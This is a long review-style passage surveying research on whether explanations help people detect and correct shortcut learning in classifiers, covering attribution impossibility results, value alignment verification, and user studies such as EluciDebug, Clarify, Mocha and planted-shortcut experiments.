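The sampling formula shows how a constraint that rules out candidate models reduces the number of labels needed. A model that is wrong on at least a fraction *e* of cases agrees with *n* random labels with probability at most (1 − *e*)ⁿ, so the chance that any such model among *N* candidates agrees with all the labels is at most *N*(1 − *e*)ⁿ. With a million candidates and *e* set to 1%, about 1,670 labels bring this bound below 5%. If a constraint leaves only 1,000 candidates, about 985 labels are enough. The person can state the constraint on images that nobody has labeled.

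Most models have continuous weights, so there are infinitely many candidates. Pukdee and colleagues therefore replace the count with the Rademacher complexity *R*ₙ, which measures how well the models in a class can fit *n* labels assigned at random. Let *H*(*τ*) be the class of models that violate the constraint by at most *τ* on average. Leaving out a correction for having tested the constraint on a limited number of inputs, their bound is

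error of the trained model ≤ error of the best model in *H*(*τ*) + 2*R*ₙ(*H*(*τ*)) + 2√(ln(4/*δ*) / 2*n*),

and it holds with probability 1 − *δ*. A tighter constraint makes the middle term smaller. It can also make the first term larger, because the best model overall may violate the constraint. If a radiologist rules out a region where disease does in fact show, extra labels cannot make up for the loss.

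They work out the linear case for inputs spread evenly over a sphere. The constraint says that the model's weights must point within an angle *τ* of a given direction. Without it, the standard bound on the complexity is *B*/√*n*, where *B* limits the size of the weights. The constraint multiplies this by

*p* sin *τ* + (1 − *p*)/2,

where *p* approaches 1 as the number of features grows, so with many features the factor is about sin *τ*. If the person knows the direction to within 30 degrees, the complexity term is half as large. Because the term shrinks with the square root of *n*, a quarter of the labels then brings it down to its old size. Knowing the direction to within 6 degrees reduces the labels needed for this term to about a hundredth.

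The benefit is harder to get with neural networks. For a network with one hidden layer of *m* units, the constraint limits how much the network's gradient can differ from that of a reference network. The new bound improves on the standard one only if the gradients differ by less than 2*B*/3*m*, where *B* is now the limit on the total weight on the units' outputs. With 1,000 units and a total weight of 10, the gradients must differ by less than 0.007.

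Users who correct explanations supply much less than this. The correction "ignore the tag" does not specify which direction is right. A linear model of a 28-by-28-pixel image has 784 weights, and ruling out a square of 16 pixels leaves 768, so the constraint hardly shrinks the class of possible models. The constraint is still valuable because it removes the one wrong model that labels from the first hospital cannot remove. The bound does not include this benefit because it measures error on the same kind of data that supplied the labels. For the same reason, it does not guarantee anything about error at a second hospital.

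The constraint must also carry over to inputs other than those on which the person stated it, and Pukdee and colleagues note that an arbitrary constraint may not. In their tests with small networks, a simple penalty much like Ross and colleagues' did not reliably enforce the constraint on new data. They got better results by alternating between training a copy of the model that obeys the constraint and training the model to imitate this copy on unlabeled data. They also tried rough constraints on real text, such as a rule that "delicious" indicates a favorable restaurant review. Their method was more accurate than the alternatives in most of these tests, so even an imperfect constraint can help.

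### What attribution scores cannot settle

More often, a person receives an explanation of a finished model and wants to infer how the model behaves. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that this inference can fail completely for two of the most widely used methods, SHAP and Integrated Gradients. Both methods give each feature of an input a score. They are complete, meaning that the scores add up to the difference between the model's output for that input and its average output for one or more baseline inputs, such as an all-black image. They are also linear in the sense that if the model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, each feature gets the score it would have if its function were the whole model.

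The theorem makes two further assumptions. The baseline must include values outside the neighborhood the user is asking about, and the class of possible models must be rich enough to contain simple functions made of straight pieces, as the class of neural networks is. The user asks how the output responds when one feature changes slightly, for instance whether it depends on the pixels of a watermark. She then applies any test she likes to the attribution score. Its sensitivity is the chance that it detects the dependence when it exists, its specificity is the chance that it reports none when there is none, and both are for the least favorable model. The result is

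specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity,

which a coin toss also achieves.

For example, a model's only input might be the darkness of a tag, from 0 for no tag to 1 for black, with a baseline of 0. Completeness then requires the tag's score to equal the model's output for the image minus its output without a tag. For a gray tag of darkness 0.5, a model that always outputs 1 gives a score of 0. So does a model whose output falls from 1 to 0 as the darkness rises to 0.25 and then climbs back, passing through 1 at 0.5. The two scores are identical, even though a slight change in the tag's darkness would change only the second model's output.

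In this example, the score at least shows what removing the tag would do, but with two inputs it can fail to show even that. Suppose a tag raises the model's output for illness by 1 when the lungs look diseased and lowers it by 1 when they look like those in the baseline image. SHAP averages the two effects and gives the tag a score of zero, although covering the tag on this patient's X-ray would change the model's output by 1.

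The theorem is about the worst case, and explanation methods may do better on trained networks, so Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets. They found out which features mattered by changing each one by up to 10% of its range and recording how much the output varied. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to guessing in almost all the tests. Plain gradients and LIME did much better on some of the five tabular datasets, but every method was close to guessing on the three image datasets. The image tests are less relevant to a radiologist than they seem, because each feature was a single pixel and she looks at whole regions of a map. However, the theorem also covers groups of features.

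Some questions escape the result. All the methods recover a linear model correctly, and the gradient correctly answers questions about sufficiently tiny changes. The user can also skip the attribution and run the model repeatedly on altered inputs. If the output cannot change faster than a known rate *L*, then *n* random changes of up to *δ* in one feature reveal an effect of size *ε* with probability

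1 − (1 − 2*ε*/*Lδ*)ⁿ,

which is the sampling formula again. With a rate of 1, changes of up to 5% and an effect of 1%, five runs find the effect 92% of the time. For ten pixels that may act in any combination, Bilodeau and colleagues put the number at roughly 20,000 runs, and it grows exponentially with the number of pixels.

A user who suspects a particular shortcut needs far fewer. *XAudit* (Yadav, Moshkovitz and Chaudhuri, 2022) describes an auditor who wants to know whether a model reacts to pen marks on X-rays. The auditor submits pairs of inputs that are identical except for the marks and looks for a pair with different predictions. If 1% of pairs would reveal the dependence, testing about 300 random pairs gives a 95% chance of finding one. The tag model changes its answer whenever someone adds or removes a tag, so a single pair is enough to reveal the dependence.

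An explanation can reduce the 300 pairs to one query if the model is a linear classifier. The auditor asks for a counterfactual explanation, the nearest input that the model would classify differently. With a linear classifier, the shortest path across the boundary is parallel to the weight vector, so the counterfactual changes the pen marks exactly when their weight is not zero. Yadav and colleagues assume that the auditor knows the model is linear and that whoever holds the model answers truthfully. Other explanations help less. In the worst case, an anchor, which describes a region around the input where the prediction stays the same, gives the auditor no information beyond the prediction.

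### When an explanation is informative

The counterfactual was useful because the model was known to be linear. In *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) generalize this dependence on prior knowledge to models of tabular data. They start with all the models the user considers possible and keep those that agree with the prediction she has seen. An explanation is informative if it also rules out some pattern of predictions on a random sample of other inputs.

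By this definition, a gradient is informative about a linear function, because the gradient and one prediction determine the whole function. If the function may also have wiggles, however small, the gradient becomes completely uninformative, because bending the function very close to the chosen point can give it any slope there without changing its value at any sampled input. Limiting how fast the slope can change makes the gradient informative again. This fits Heo and colleagues' finding that the gradient penalty worked better when training also made the network smoother. Bilodeau and colleagues make an exception for gradients when the change to the input is small enough, but a user who does not know how fast the slope can change does not know how small that is.

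Günther and colleagues prove similar results for other kinds of explanation. SHAP is uninformative about decision trees of unlimited depth but informative about trees of limited depth. An ordinary counterfactual, without a guarantee that it is the nearest, is uninformative about differentiable functions in general. Collecting a finite number of explanations does not help. Their definition is strict, since an explanation that only makes some models more probable than others counts as uninformative. Günther and colleagues accept that a developer looking for bugs may still get useful hints from explanations, but she cannot draw a sound conclusion from them unless she knows that the model is simple.

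Correlated features cause a separate difficulty. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that no ranking of such features can be faithful, stable and complete. Suppose tags and dark borders always appear on the same images. One training run may produce a model that relies on the tag, and the next an equally accurate model that relies on the border. To be faithful to both models, a ranking must either change between runs, which makes it unstable, or declare a tie, which makes it incomplete. A radiologist who retrains after every correction could see the tag drop in the ranking for this reason alone. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) finds that scores for single features can fail even for very simple functions with one group of correlated features. It proposes scoring whole groups instead, so the tag and the border would share a score.

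All of these results assume that the explanation really comes from the model. *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee, 2024) examines whether users could verify this by pooling the predictions and explanations they have received and checking them for consistency. With many features, the number of queries they need can be impractically large, because each explanation applies only to a small region and users seldom have several cases in the same region.

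### Certifying that an agent shares a person's goals

With strong enough assumptions, a very short test can settle even what an agent is trying to achieve. Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2020), in *Value Alignment Verification*, compare what they are looking for to a driving test. The person has a reward function *R*, which assigns a number to every state of the world. The agent is aligned to within *ε* if, from every starting state *s*,

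*V**(*s*) − *V*(*s*) ≤ *ε*,

where *V*(*s*) is the total future reward its behavior can be expected to earn by the person's standards, and *V**(*s*) is the most that any behavior could earn. Later rewards count for less. Exact alignment means that *ε* is zero.

Their main theorem assumes that the person can write down her reward function, that the agent always acts to maximize some reward function of its own, and that both functions are weighted sums of the same known features. Take any state, an action *a* that is best by the person's standards and an action *b* that is not. Let Φ(*a*) and Φ(*b*) be the totals of each feature to expect after each action if the agent then follows her best policy. With *w*′ as the agent's weights, the test is whether

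*w*′ · (Φ(*a*) − Φ(*b*)) > 0

for every such comparison. If so, everything the agent might do is also best for the person. Many comparisons repeat one another, and the tester can drop those. The inequality has to be strict because an agent that is indifferent to everything could behave perfectly and could equally well do anything else.

In one example, an agent crosses an island to reach a goal. The person's reward is 50 for the goal, −1 for each square of land and −50 for each square of water. Two questions are enough to certify any agent that meets the assumptions: whether it prefers reaching the goal to visiting more land, and whether it prefers land to water.

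If a tester can only watch what an agent does, and knows nothing about how it chooses, no finite number of observations can certify exact alignment. An agent that picks a right action 99% of the time in some state has a 37% chance of passing 100 observations of that state, like the model at the start of this section. Assuming that the agent maximizes a fixed reward function lets the tester infer its behavior elsewhere from a few answers.

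Brown and colleagues also prove that a tester can use two test environments to certify approximate alignment across infinitely many environments with the same states and reward function. The tester must be able to build any environment and obtain the agent's complete policy in each, which is hardly possible outside a simulation.

People usually cannot write down their reward function, so Brown and colleagues also tried to infer it from answers about which of two car journeys is better. When a program with a known reward function gave the answers, the best tests judged every agent correctly, and one of them needed only six questions. In a pilot study with real people's answers, the test was right 72% of the time. They give few details of the pilot, but accuracy would probably drop if people's answers were less consistent than the program's.

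The assumption that the person and the agent share the same features is the hardest to meet when the concern is that the agent has learned a shortcut. If the radiologist's list of features leaves out the tag, an agent can give heavy weight to tags and still answer every question about lungs as she would. Brown and colleagues reply that robots can now detect when their features fail to explain a person's input, and can ask what is missing. That helps when the robot lacks a feature that the person uses, but in the tag example the radiologist is the one missing a feature.

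## Experiments in which people build and correct classifiers

Programs supplied most of the corrections in the tests on neural networks. A smaller group of experiments asked people to build or improve a classifier. What these experiments show depends on what the researchers measured. Accuracy on new examples from the same source as the training data shows how well the classifier handles data of that kind. Testing people's understanding shows whether they know what the classifier relies on. To find out whether the classifier has learned the intended concept, researchers need examples that the concept and a likely shortcut would lead it to label differently, and few of the experiments included any.

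### EluciDebug and its principles

*Principles of Explanatory Debugging to Personalize Interactive Machine Learning* (Kulesza, Burnett and colleagues, 2015) describes an engineer, Alice, who wants her email program to file messages from her colleague Bob by topic. If she moves one of his messages about hockey into the sports folder, that label doesn't indicate whether she chose the folder because of the topic or the sender. The paper's program, EluciDebug, therefore shows Alice which words it uses to classify messages, and she corrects it by changing them.

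The researchers want an explanation to be sound, meaning that everything in it is true of the actual model. A decision tree that approximates a neural network would not be sound. They also want an explanation to be complete, so a list of the ten most influential words is not enough if the model uses 10,000. But an explanation must not overwhelm the user, and for most models it cannot meet all three demands. EluciDebug avoids this conflict by simplifying the model instead of the explanation. It starts with only the ten words that best separate the folders in the training messages, and the researchers set an upper limit of 50. For each message, it shows the words that affected the prediction, sized by their influence, along with the number of messages in each folder and its confidence in the prediction.

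The other principles concern corrections. The explanation should be actionable, so Alice can add a word to the list, remove one, or drag a word's bar up or down to change its importance. Her changes should be reversible, so an undo button lets her go back as far as she likes. The program should always honor her feedback, because people stop giving feedback that seems to have no effect. It should also show the small effects of her changes, since a single correction may not move any message to another folder. EluciDebug marks every rise or fall in confidence with an arrow and puts a gray background behind messages whose predicted folder has just changed.

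### What dragging a bar does

EluciDebug uses naive Bayes, a standard method that treats each word as separate evidence. To score a folder, it starts with the folder's share of the training messages and multiplies this by the probability of each word in the new message, once for every time the word occurs. The folder with the highest score wins. The probability of a word in a folder is

(*p* + *F*) / (Σ*p* + Σ*F*),

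where *F* is the number of times the word occurs in that folder's training messages and the sums run over all the words on the list. The smoothing count *p* is normally 1, and it prevents a word that has never occurred in a folder from reducing the whole score to zero. Dragging a bar changes *p*, as if the program had seen the word more often than it really has.

Suppose the list has 10 words, and each folder contains a total of 40 occurrences of them. "Ice" occurs twice in hockey and once in baseball. Alice then drags the hockey bar for "ice" until its smoothing count is 10.

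| | "Ice" in hockey | "Ice" in baseball | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | (1 + 2) / (10 + 40) = 0.06 | (1 + 1) / (10 + 40) = 0.04 | 1.5 |
| After | (10 + 2) / (19 + 40) = 0.20 | (1 + 1) / (10 + 40) = 0.04 | 5.1 |

If the folders are equally large and a message contains "ice" once and no other word on the list, the probability that the message is about hockey rises from 60% to 84%.

As Alice labels more messages, the real counts grow and would gradually outweigh her correction. If the hockey folder grew tenfold, to 400 occurrences with 20 of "ice", a smoothing count of 10 would give "ice" a probability of only 0.07. EluciDebug therefore increases the smoothing counts in proportion to the real ones, which keeps the probability at 0.20.

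Removing a word can correct a shortcut. Suppose "Bob" is on the list and occurs three times in hockey and never in baseball, while "pitcher" occurs twice in baseball and never in hockey. When Bob writes about a pitcher, the program gives hockey a probability of 57%, because his name outweighs the topic. If Alice deletes "Bob", the probability of hockey falls to 26%. Unlike a gradient penalty on a neural network, deleting the word guarantees that the program can no longer use it. The program could still use other words that accompany Bob's name, such as the name of his department.

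### Thirty minutes with EluciDebug

Kulesza and colleagues recruited 77 people with little or no programming experience to separate messages about hockey from those about baseball. The program started with five labeled messages on each sport and 1,185 unlabeled ones. Forty people used the full version of EluciDebug, and 37 used a version without explanations, in which they could only label messages. Both groups had 30 minutes to make the predictions as accurate as possible.

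The researchers measured accuracy by F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which is high only if both are high. For a hockey folder, precision is the share of messages in it that are about hockey, and recall is the share of all hockey messages that ended up there. People with the full version reached an average F1 of 0.85, compared with 0.77 for those who could only label. Each action (labeling a message, or adding, removing or adjusting a word) raised F1 on average by 0.34% with the full version and 0.16% without it. The gain per action favors people who do less, because early corrections tend to help more than later ones. But when the researchers compared the groups after equal numbers of actions, the people who could only label were never ahead.

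On average, people with the full version removed 7.4 of the program's ten original words and added 34.5 of their own. This suggests they found most of the original words unconvincing, which is not surprising for a list drawn from ten messages.

To test understanding, the researchers gave participants three short training messages about swimming and tennis and asked how the program would classify 12 others, and why. They graded only the reasons, because people could guess the topic. For each test message, only one thing could explain the prediction: an obvious word such as the name of the sport, a less obvious word that happened to appear in the training messages, or the number of training messages on each topic.

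| What explained the prediction | Highest possible score | Labels only | Full version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obvious word | 8 | 6.7 | 7.3 |
| Less obvious word | 8 | 2.8 | 6.8 |
| Number of messages | 8 | 0.6 | 1.8 |
| Total | 24 | 10.4 | 15.8 |

The total score was 52% higher with the full version, mostly because of the less obvious words. These words matter most for finding shortcuts, because a person who assumes that a program uses only sensible words will not look for others. However, the people who had used the full version also received a list of the program's important words during the test. Their higher score shows that they could apply such a list, but it is weaker evidence of what they had learned in the preceding half hour.

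The scores for the number of messages are more discouraging. Most people in both groups got every question about this number wrong, even though EluciDebug had displayed it with every prediction. People can see a factor for half an hour without adding it to their mental model, their own picture of how the program works.

People with better mental models also tended to have better classifiers, but the correlation was weak (0.28). It covers both groups together, so some of it may reflect that only one group had the explanations.

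### Labeling more or explaining more

People who could only label messages labeled an average of 182, compared with 47 for people who could also correct words. Kulesza and colleagues later recomputed all the classifiers using every word in the labeled messages instead of a short list. The classifiers from people who had only labeled now scored higher, with an F1 of 0.94 against 0.87.

The recomputation used only the labels and discarded the word corrections, so it compared classifiers trained on 182 labels with classifiers trained on 47. The result shows that half an hour spent entirely on labeling can produce a more accurate classifier than half an hour divided between labeling and explaining, but it does not show that the corrections did harm. Kulesza and colleagues suggest that combining the two may work best where labeling is quick.

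In the recomputation, the labeling group's classifiers also scored 0.77 with ten words and 0.94 with all the words, using the same labels. The researchers had earlier found no benefit from lists longer than ten words, but they had tested no more than 50. The best classifier in the experiment therefore used far too many words for anyone to inspect comfortably, and nobody had inspected it.

Labeling a message took only roughly ten seconds in this experiment. Explaining is more attractive when labels are harder to get or one correction applies to many examples. Murty, Manning and colleagues (2022), in *Fixing Model Bugs with Natural Language Patches*, let developers correct a language model with statements such as "if a review gives 2 stars, the sentiment is negative". One to seven such statements raised accuracy by about 1 to 4 points on the kinds of review they covered. Developers could need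 as many as 100 labeled examples to match the effect of a small set of statements.

The strongest reason for explaining is that telling a model to ignore the tag can rule out a shortcut that more labels from the same hospital would reinforce. Both studies measure the trade-off by accuracy, which leaves out this benefit. The EluciDebug experiment could not measure it because there was no known shortcut and the test messages came from the same discussion groups as the training messages.

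### Describing a model's mistakes in a sentence

*Clarify* (Lee, Lam and colleagues, 2024) tested people on models with known shortcuts. Its program, also called Clarify, shows a person validation images from one class, with the images that a trained classifier got right on the left and those it got wrong on the right. The person looks for a difference and completes the sentence "The AI is often wrong on images that have ____ in it."

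The program then uses CLIP, a model trained to match images with text, to measure how well each image fits the phrase. It divides the images at a threshold and calculates an error score:

error score = 2 × (balanced accuracy − 0.5).

Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of misclassified images that the phrase fits and the share of correctly classified images that it doesn't fit. If "red" fits 80% of the misclassified images and 30% of the correctly classified ones, these shares are 80% and 70%, so balanced accuracy is 75% and the score is 0.5. A useless phrase scores 0 and a perfect one scores 1. The person sees the score and can try another phrase.

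Retraining uses the phrase to divide the training images of that class into two groups, then minimizes the larger of the two groups' average losses. In the invented hospital, the 50 ill patients without tags make up 5% of the ill patients, so they have little influence in ordinary training. With Clarify, the loss for ill patients would depend only on these 50 until the model did as well on them as on the rest. The radiologist would not have to mark any images, though Lee and colleagues warn that CLIP has limited coverage of medical images.

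The 26 participants had some programming experience but needed no knowledge of machine learning. One classifier distinguished water birds from land birds and tended to rely on the background. The other identified blond hair in photographs of faces and tended to rely on gender. Participants spent an average of 2.7 minutes on each classifier. Images were grouped by class and shortcut, so water birds on land formed one group. The table gives accuracy for the worst group and average accuracy over all images.

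| Training | Birds: worst group | Birds: average | Faces: worst group | Faces: average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 63.4% | 96.0% | 31.1% | 95.4% |
| Both classes weighted equally | 48.6% | 95.2% | 65.8% | 93.4% |
| Clarify, average over people | 69.8% | 84.1% | 83.7% | 93.2% |
| Clarify, best person | 82.5% | 90.7% | 88.8% | 92.9% |
| Shortcut labeled in every image | 81.3% | 88.1% | 89.2% | 91.8% |

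On the faces, a few minutes of looking brought the worst group's accuracy almost to the level that the last method reached with a shortcut label for every image. Weighting the classes equally, which requires no human help, gives about two thirds of the improvement over ordinary training, but the rest is still 18 points. On the birds, the average person raised the worst group's accuracy by only 6 points and lowered average accuracy by 12. Some loss is normal when a model gives up a shortcut, but the method with full labels lost less average accuracy and improved the worst group more.

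Worst-group accuracy is the closest measure in these experiments to a test of the intended concept, since a model that relies on the background will do badly on water birds on land. But it detects reliance only on the shortcut that defines the groups. The averages are also somewhat inflated, because Lee and colleagues counted each person's phrase with the highest worst-group accuracy. A user without shortcut labels would have to choose by the error score, which sometimes favored a different phrase.

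Most of the best phrases for the birds named a background, such as "forest" or "water", so many people did detect the shortcut. But the best phrase a person found did not always describe the known shortcut. The list also includes "beak" and "seagulls" for the birds, and "smiles" and "buns" for the faces. Some people gave answers too general to be useful, such as that the model was wrong.

For the faces, people also pointed out that the model often missed dark blond and bleached hair. Lee and colleagues count these errors as newly discovered shortcuts. The errors could equally reflect disagreement about which hair counts as "blond", in which case the model needs a clearer definition rather than a correction.

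The researchers themselves then used Clarify on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, and found 31 weaknesses. For instance, the model recognized sliding doors in buildings but not on cars. Retraining raised average accuracy on the difficult images from 21.1% to 28.7% and lowered overall accuracy by only 0.2 points. This shows what experts can do with the method when helped by automatically suggested keywords, not what an ordinary user would find.

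Lee and colleagues retrained the models after the study, so the 26 people never saw whether their corrections had worked. The method also depends on mistakes, so the right-hand side of the screen would be empty if the tag matched the diagnosis in every validation image.

### Near misses

One way around this problem is to invent examples on which the model is likely to fail. CAIPI does this by altering the part of an image that the user has marked. *Supporting Co-Adaptive Machine Teaching through Human Concept Learning and Cognitive Theories* (Gebreegziabher, Glassman and colleagues, 2024) presents Mocha, a program for classifying sentences that invents such examples before the user has noticed anything wrong. Its classifier learns readable word patterns. From a few labeled restaurant reviews, it might learn that any sentence with "delicious" or "good" is about the food. A language model then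 rewrites one of the sentences so that it still fits the pattern but probably belongs to another category, such as "Breakfast was good but overpriced". The user labels the new sentence, and the classifier trains on it.

Eighteen people used Mocha to label either business reviews by subject or sentences from tales by emotion. One participant noticed that the classifier had learned to recognize fear by the word "sister" and its synonyms. It was labeling the sentences correctly, so counting its mistakes would not have revealed the problem. The participant then labeled near misses, which mentioned a sister but expressed some other emotion, and saw the classifier drop the pattern within the same session.

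The new patterns for fear were "frighten" or "stand", and "small". Gebreegziabher and colleagues consider them closer to the intended concept. "Frighten" is closer, but "small" and "stand" have little more to do with fear than "sister" does, and removing them would take more rounds of the same work.

Across the 18 people, F1 averaged 0.52 when the classifier trained only on the original sentences and 0.72 when it also trained on the near misses. It rose for 16 people and fell for the other two, in one case from 0.92 to 0.78. The near misses also gave the classifier more labels to train on, and the comparison does not show how much of the gain came from that alone. The researchers took each person's final labels as the right answers, so F1 measured how well the classifier's labels matched those of the person who trained it. Apart from the story of "sister", the study did not test whether they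 matched for the right reasons.

Personal labels made sense because people understood the categories differently. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce, people's labels for the emotions agreed with one another's at 0.41, while each classifier's labels agreed with those of the person who taught it at 0.87. The researchers used slightly different formulas for the two figures. The near misses also changed what people meant by a category. One person began with a narrow idea of "service" and decided during the session that it should include remarks about the staff.

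### Labels, rules and prompts

People who filter their own social media have personal concepts of this kind, and nobody else can supply the right answers. Wang, Yurechko and colleagues (2024), in *End User Authoring of Personalized Content Classifiers*, asked 37 people without programming experience to imagine that they had posted videos about gun control and wanted to remove unwanted comments. Each person first marked 100 real comments as "keep" or "remove" to serve as a test. Then each built three filters, with 15 minutes for each, in random order:

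- For the first kind of filter, the person labeled comments, and the program chose which ones to ask about.
- For the second, the person wrote rules, such as removing any comment that contains both an insult and the name of a party.
- For the third, the person described the unwanted comments in words, and a version of GPT-4 applied the description.

Prompting gave the highest F1, 0.14 above labeling and 0.11 above rules. The whole advantage came from recall, which was 0.21 higher than with labeling and 0.23 higher than with rules. Accuracy was the same for all three kinds of filter. People writing prompts reached 95% of their best F1 within five minutes on average.

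People wanted to remove about 35 of the 100 comments on average, so a filter with 0.2 higher recall removes about seven more of them. If the total number of mistakes stays the same, it must also remove about seven more comments that the person wanted to keep. Whether that is an improvement depends on the person. One participant preferred to see even infuriating comments for fear of ending up in an echo chamber, while another thought it far worse to let an unwanted comment through than to remove a wanted one.

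After the first few minutes, people found it hard to improve their prompts. Some could not get the model to distinguish a mild insult from a serious attack, or a threat from a harmless use of the word "shoot". One person pasted an unwanted comment into the prompt, and the filter still let it through. Current language models would probably make fewer such errors than the 2023 version of GPT-4, but a better model cannot apply a distinction that the person could not put into words.

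People found labeling the least demanding method, especially when they could recognize an unwanted comment but not define one. However, they could not tell what the program had learned. One participant asked what would happen if all the comments they labeled contained the word "Texas" and the program picked up on that. The participant was describing a shortcut, and the labeling program gave them no way to check for one. It did not show its predictions during labeling, because people in a pilot study had found them confusing. Rules were the easiest to understand, and some people preferred them for that reason even though they caught fewer unwanted comments. Overall, people did not clearly prefer any of the three methods.

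The experiment measured how well people felt they understood their filters and how closely each filter agreed with its author's own judgments. Those judgments are a better test of a personal concept than strangers' labels would be, since people disagreed widely about the comments. But the test comments came from the same three videos as the training comments, so a filter that relied on "Texas" could still score well.

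*Promptimizer* (Wang, Yurechko and Zhang, 2025), a follow-up from the same group, gave people more control over the prompt. Sixteen people labeled 20 comments, and a program wrote a first prompt from those labels. In one version, people then chose which mistakes to fix, explained what they had meant, and picked among suggested changes. In the other, a program revised the prompt from the original labels. All 16 preferred to steer the revisions themselves, and they rated the resulting filters as better. But on 100 comments that each person had labeled beforehand, the two kinds of filter differed by less than 0.01 in both accuracy and F1.

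People may have fixed the mistakes they cared about most, and a test of 100 comments could easily miss those improvements. Some also changed their minds while revising. One participant decided to keep a comment they had marked for removal, and a test based on the earlier labels would count that improvement as an error. The researchers allow for a less charitable explanation, that people judged the filters by a few memorable examples or overrated them because they had worked on them. *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust* (2026) suggests that such effects depend on the task, since giving feedback can mean correcting a plain error or bringing a system closer to one's own view. With a personal filter it is usually the latter, so satisfaction with the filter depends partly on the person who made it.

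## Experiments on how well people judge a model's explanations

A person who builds a comment filter for her own use is the best judge of what it should remove. A radiologist who receives a finished X-ray model cannot decide by preference whether a patient is ill, and she did not see the data the model learned from. The model's explanations may be her only clue that it has learned a shortcut. To find out whether people notice such clues, researchers have given them models with planted faults.

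### Networks that rely on a tag, a stripe or a blur

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, imagine an engineer who receives a network for detecting arthritis in knee X-rays and does not know that it relies on a hospital tag. To recreate this situation, they trained networks on three tasks: estimating a child's bone age from a hand X-ray, grading arthritis in a knee X-ray, and naming a dog's breed. They added a shortcut to the training images of only one class, using either a hospital tag, a pattern of vertical stripes or a blurred background. For example, they put the tag on the hand X-rays of children who had not reached puberty. They call the tag and the stripes visible shortcuts and the blur a non-visible one.

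A network does not necessarily use a shortcut just because the training data contains one, so they measured its dependence with a spurious score. They took images that lacked the shortcut and that the network had assigned to some other class, added the shortcut, and counted how many switched to the shortcut's class *j*:

score = P( *f*(*x* with the shortcut) = *j*, given that *f*(*x*) ≠ *j* ).

In the invented hospital, the tag model classifies every untagged patient as healthy, and it would classify them all as ill if someone pasted tags onto their X-rays. Its score is 1, and the disease model's is 0. Adebayo and colleagues counted a network as relying on a shortcut if it scored above 0.85, and as normal if it scored below 0.1 for all three shortcuts and every class. They did not use networks between these limits, so the results concern strong dependence, which should be the easiest kind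 to detect.

They then compared explanations from the two kinds of network. For attribution maps, they used a standard index of how similar two pictures look. By their rule of thumb, 0.2 to 0.4 means weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 moderate and above 0.75 high. They calculated three measures:

- The known-shortcut measure compares the shortcut network's map, for an image that contains the shortcut, with an ideal map that highlights only the shortcut. A high value is good.
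- The cause-for-concern measure compares the maps of a shortcut network and a normal network for images without the shortcut. If it is high, a person who sees only such images has no reason to worry.
- The false-alarm measure compares the maps of the two networks for images with the shortcut. If it is high, the method casts suspicion on a sound network too.

The table gives the results on hand X-rays for two of the four attribution methods. Guided backpropagation is a variant of the input gradient that discards negative signals as they pass back through the network.

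| Measure | Tag: input gradient | Tag: guided backpropagation | Blur: input gradient | Blur: guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known shortcut | 0.65 | 0.81 | 0.21 | 0.13 |
| Cause for concern | 0.37 | 0.75 | 0.28 | 0.64 |
| False alarm | 0.51 | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.51 |

The maps highlighted the tag when the image contained one, but they did not highlight the blur even when the image contained it. They also highlighted the tag for networks that did not use it. When Adebayo and colleagues compared the normal network's maps with the ideal map of the tag, the input gradient scored 0.56, not far below the 0.65 for the network that relied on the tag. A radiologist who sees a highlighted tag therefore cannot be sure that the model uses it.

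Adebayo and colleagues conclude from the cause-for-concern measure that people can't use the maps to detect a tag or stripe they don't already suspect. This conclusion is convincing for guided backpropagation, because its maps for the two networks were very similar. For the input gradient, the similarity was 0.37, which is weak by their own rule of thumb, so the maps did differ. But a person with one network has no normal network to compare it with, and a difference alone would not tell her that a tag was the cause.

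TCAV, which scores concepts that a person names, did better when someone named the right one. It detected the tag and the stripes but not the blur, and it raised fewer false alarms than the maps. When the list contained only parts of the hand, such as the wrist and the finger joints, TCAV's scores for shortcut networks and normal networks were statistically indistinguishable. Adebayo and colleagues also examined a method that finds its own concepts by cutting images into segments. It separated the tag from the rest of the image in only a quarter of the examples and was ineffective for the stripes and the blur.

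Ranking the training images by their influence on a prediction could give a person more confidence in the worse model. A common sign of a healthy network is that the most influential images belong to the same class as the image being classified, and the share that did was higher in the shortcut networks. The influential images reveal a tag only to someone who starts from a tagged image and notices that the others have tags too.

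Whether a person discovers a shortcut therefore depends heavily on which images she inspects. To confirm with an attribution map that the model relies on the tag, she needs an image with a tag and a map for the class that the tag accompanies. If a shortcut appears only in photographs of one of ten equally common dog breeds, there is a 35% chance that ten randomly chosen photographs will include no examples of it.

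### Whether people would recommend the model

Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 people to judge networks that identified dog breeds. About half of the people had trained a machine-learning model before. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of two groups and told only one group about possible shortcuts. Participants saw a network's predictions, either alone or with one kind of explanation, and rated how likely they were to recommend the network for use, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The table gives the median ratings.

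| Shown with the predictions | No warning: normal network | No warning: shortcut network | Warning: normal network | Warning: shortcut network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Attribution maps | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Concept scores (TCAV) | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only the concept scores led people to reject the shortcut networks, and only when people had been given the warning and the shortcut was visible.

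Among people who received no warning, each type of explanation lowered the median rating of the shortcut networks from 4 with predictions alone to 3. The researchers mark these differences as statistically significant. With influential images, people also rated the normal networks 3, so they had apparently become more cautious without getting better at telling the networks apart. With maps and concept scores, they rated the normal networks a point higher than the shortcut networks, which is the right direction. But the shortcut networks' rating of 3 means undecided, and would not necessarily stop a hospital from using a faulty model.

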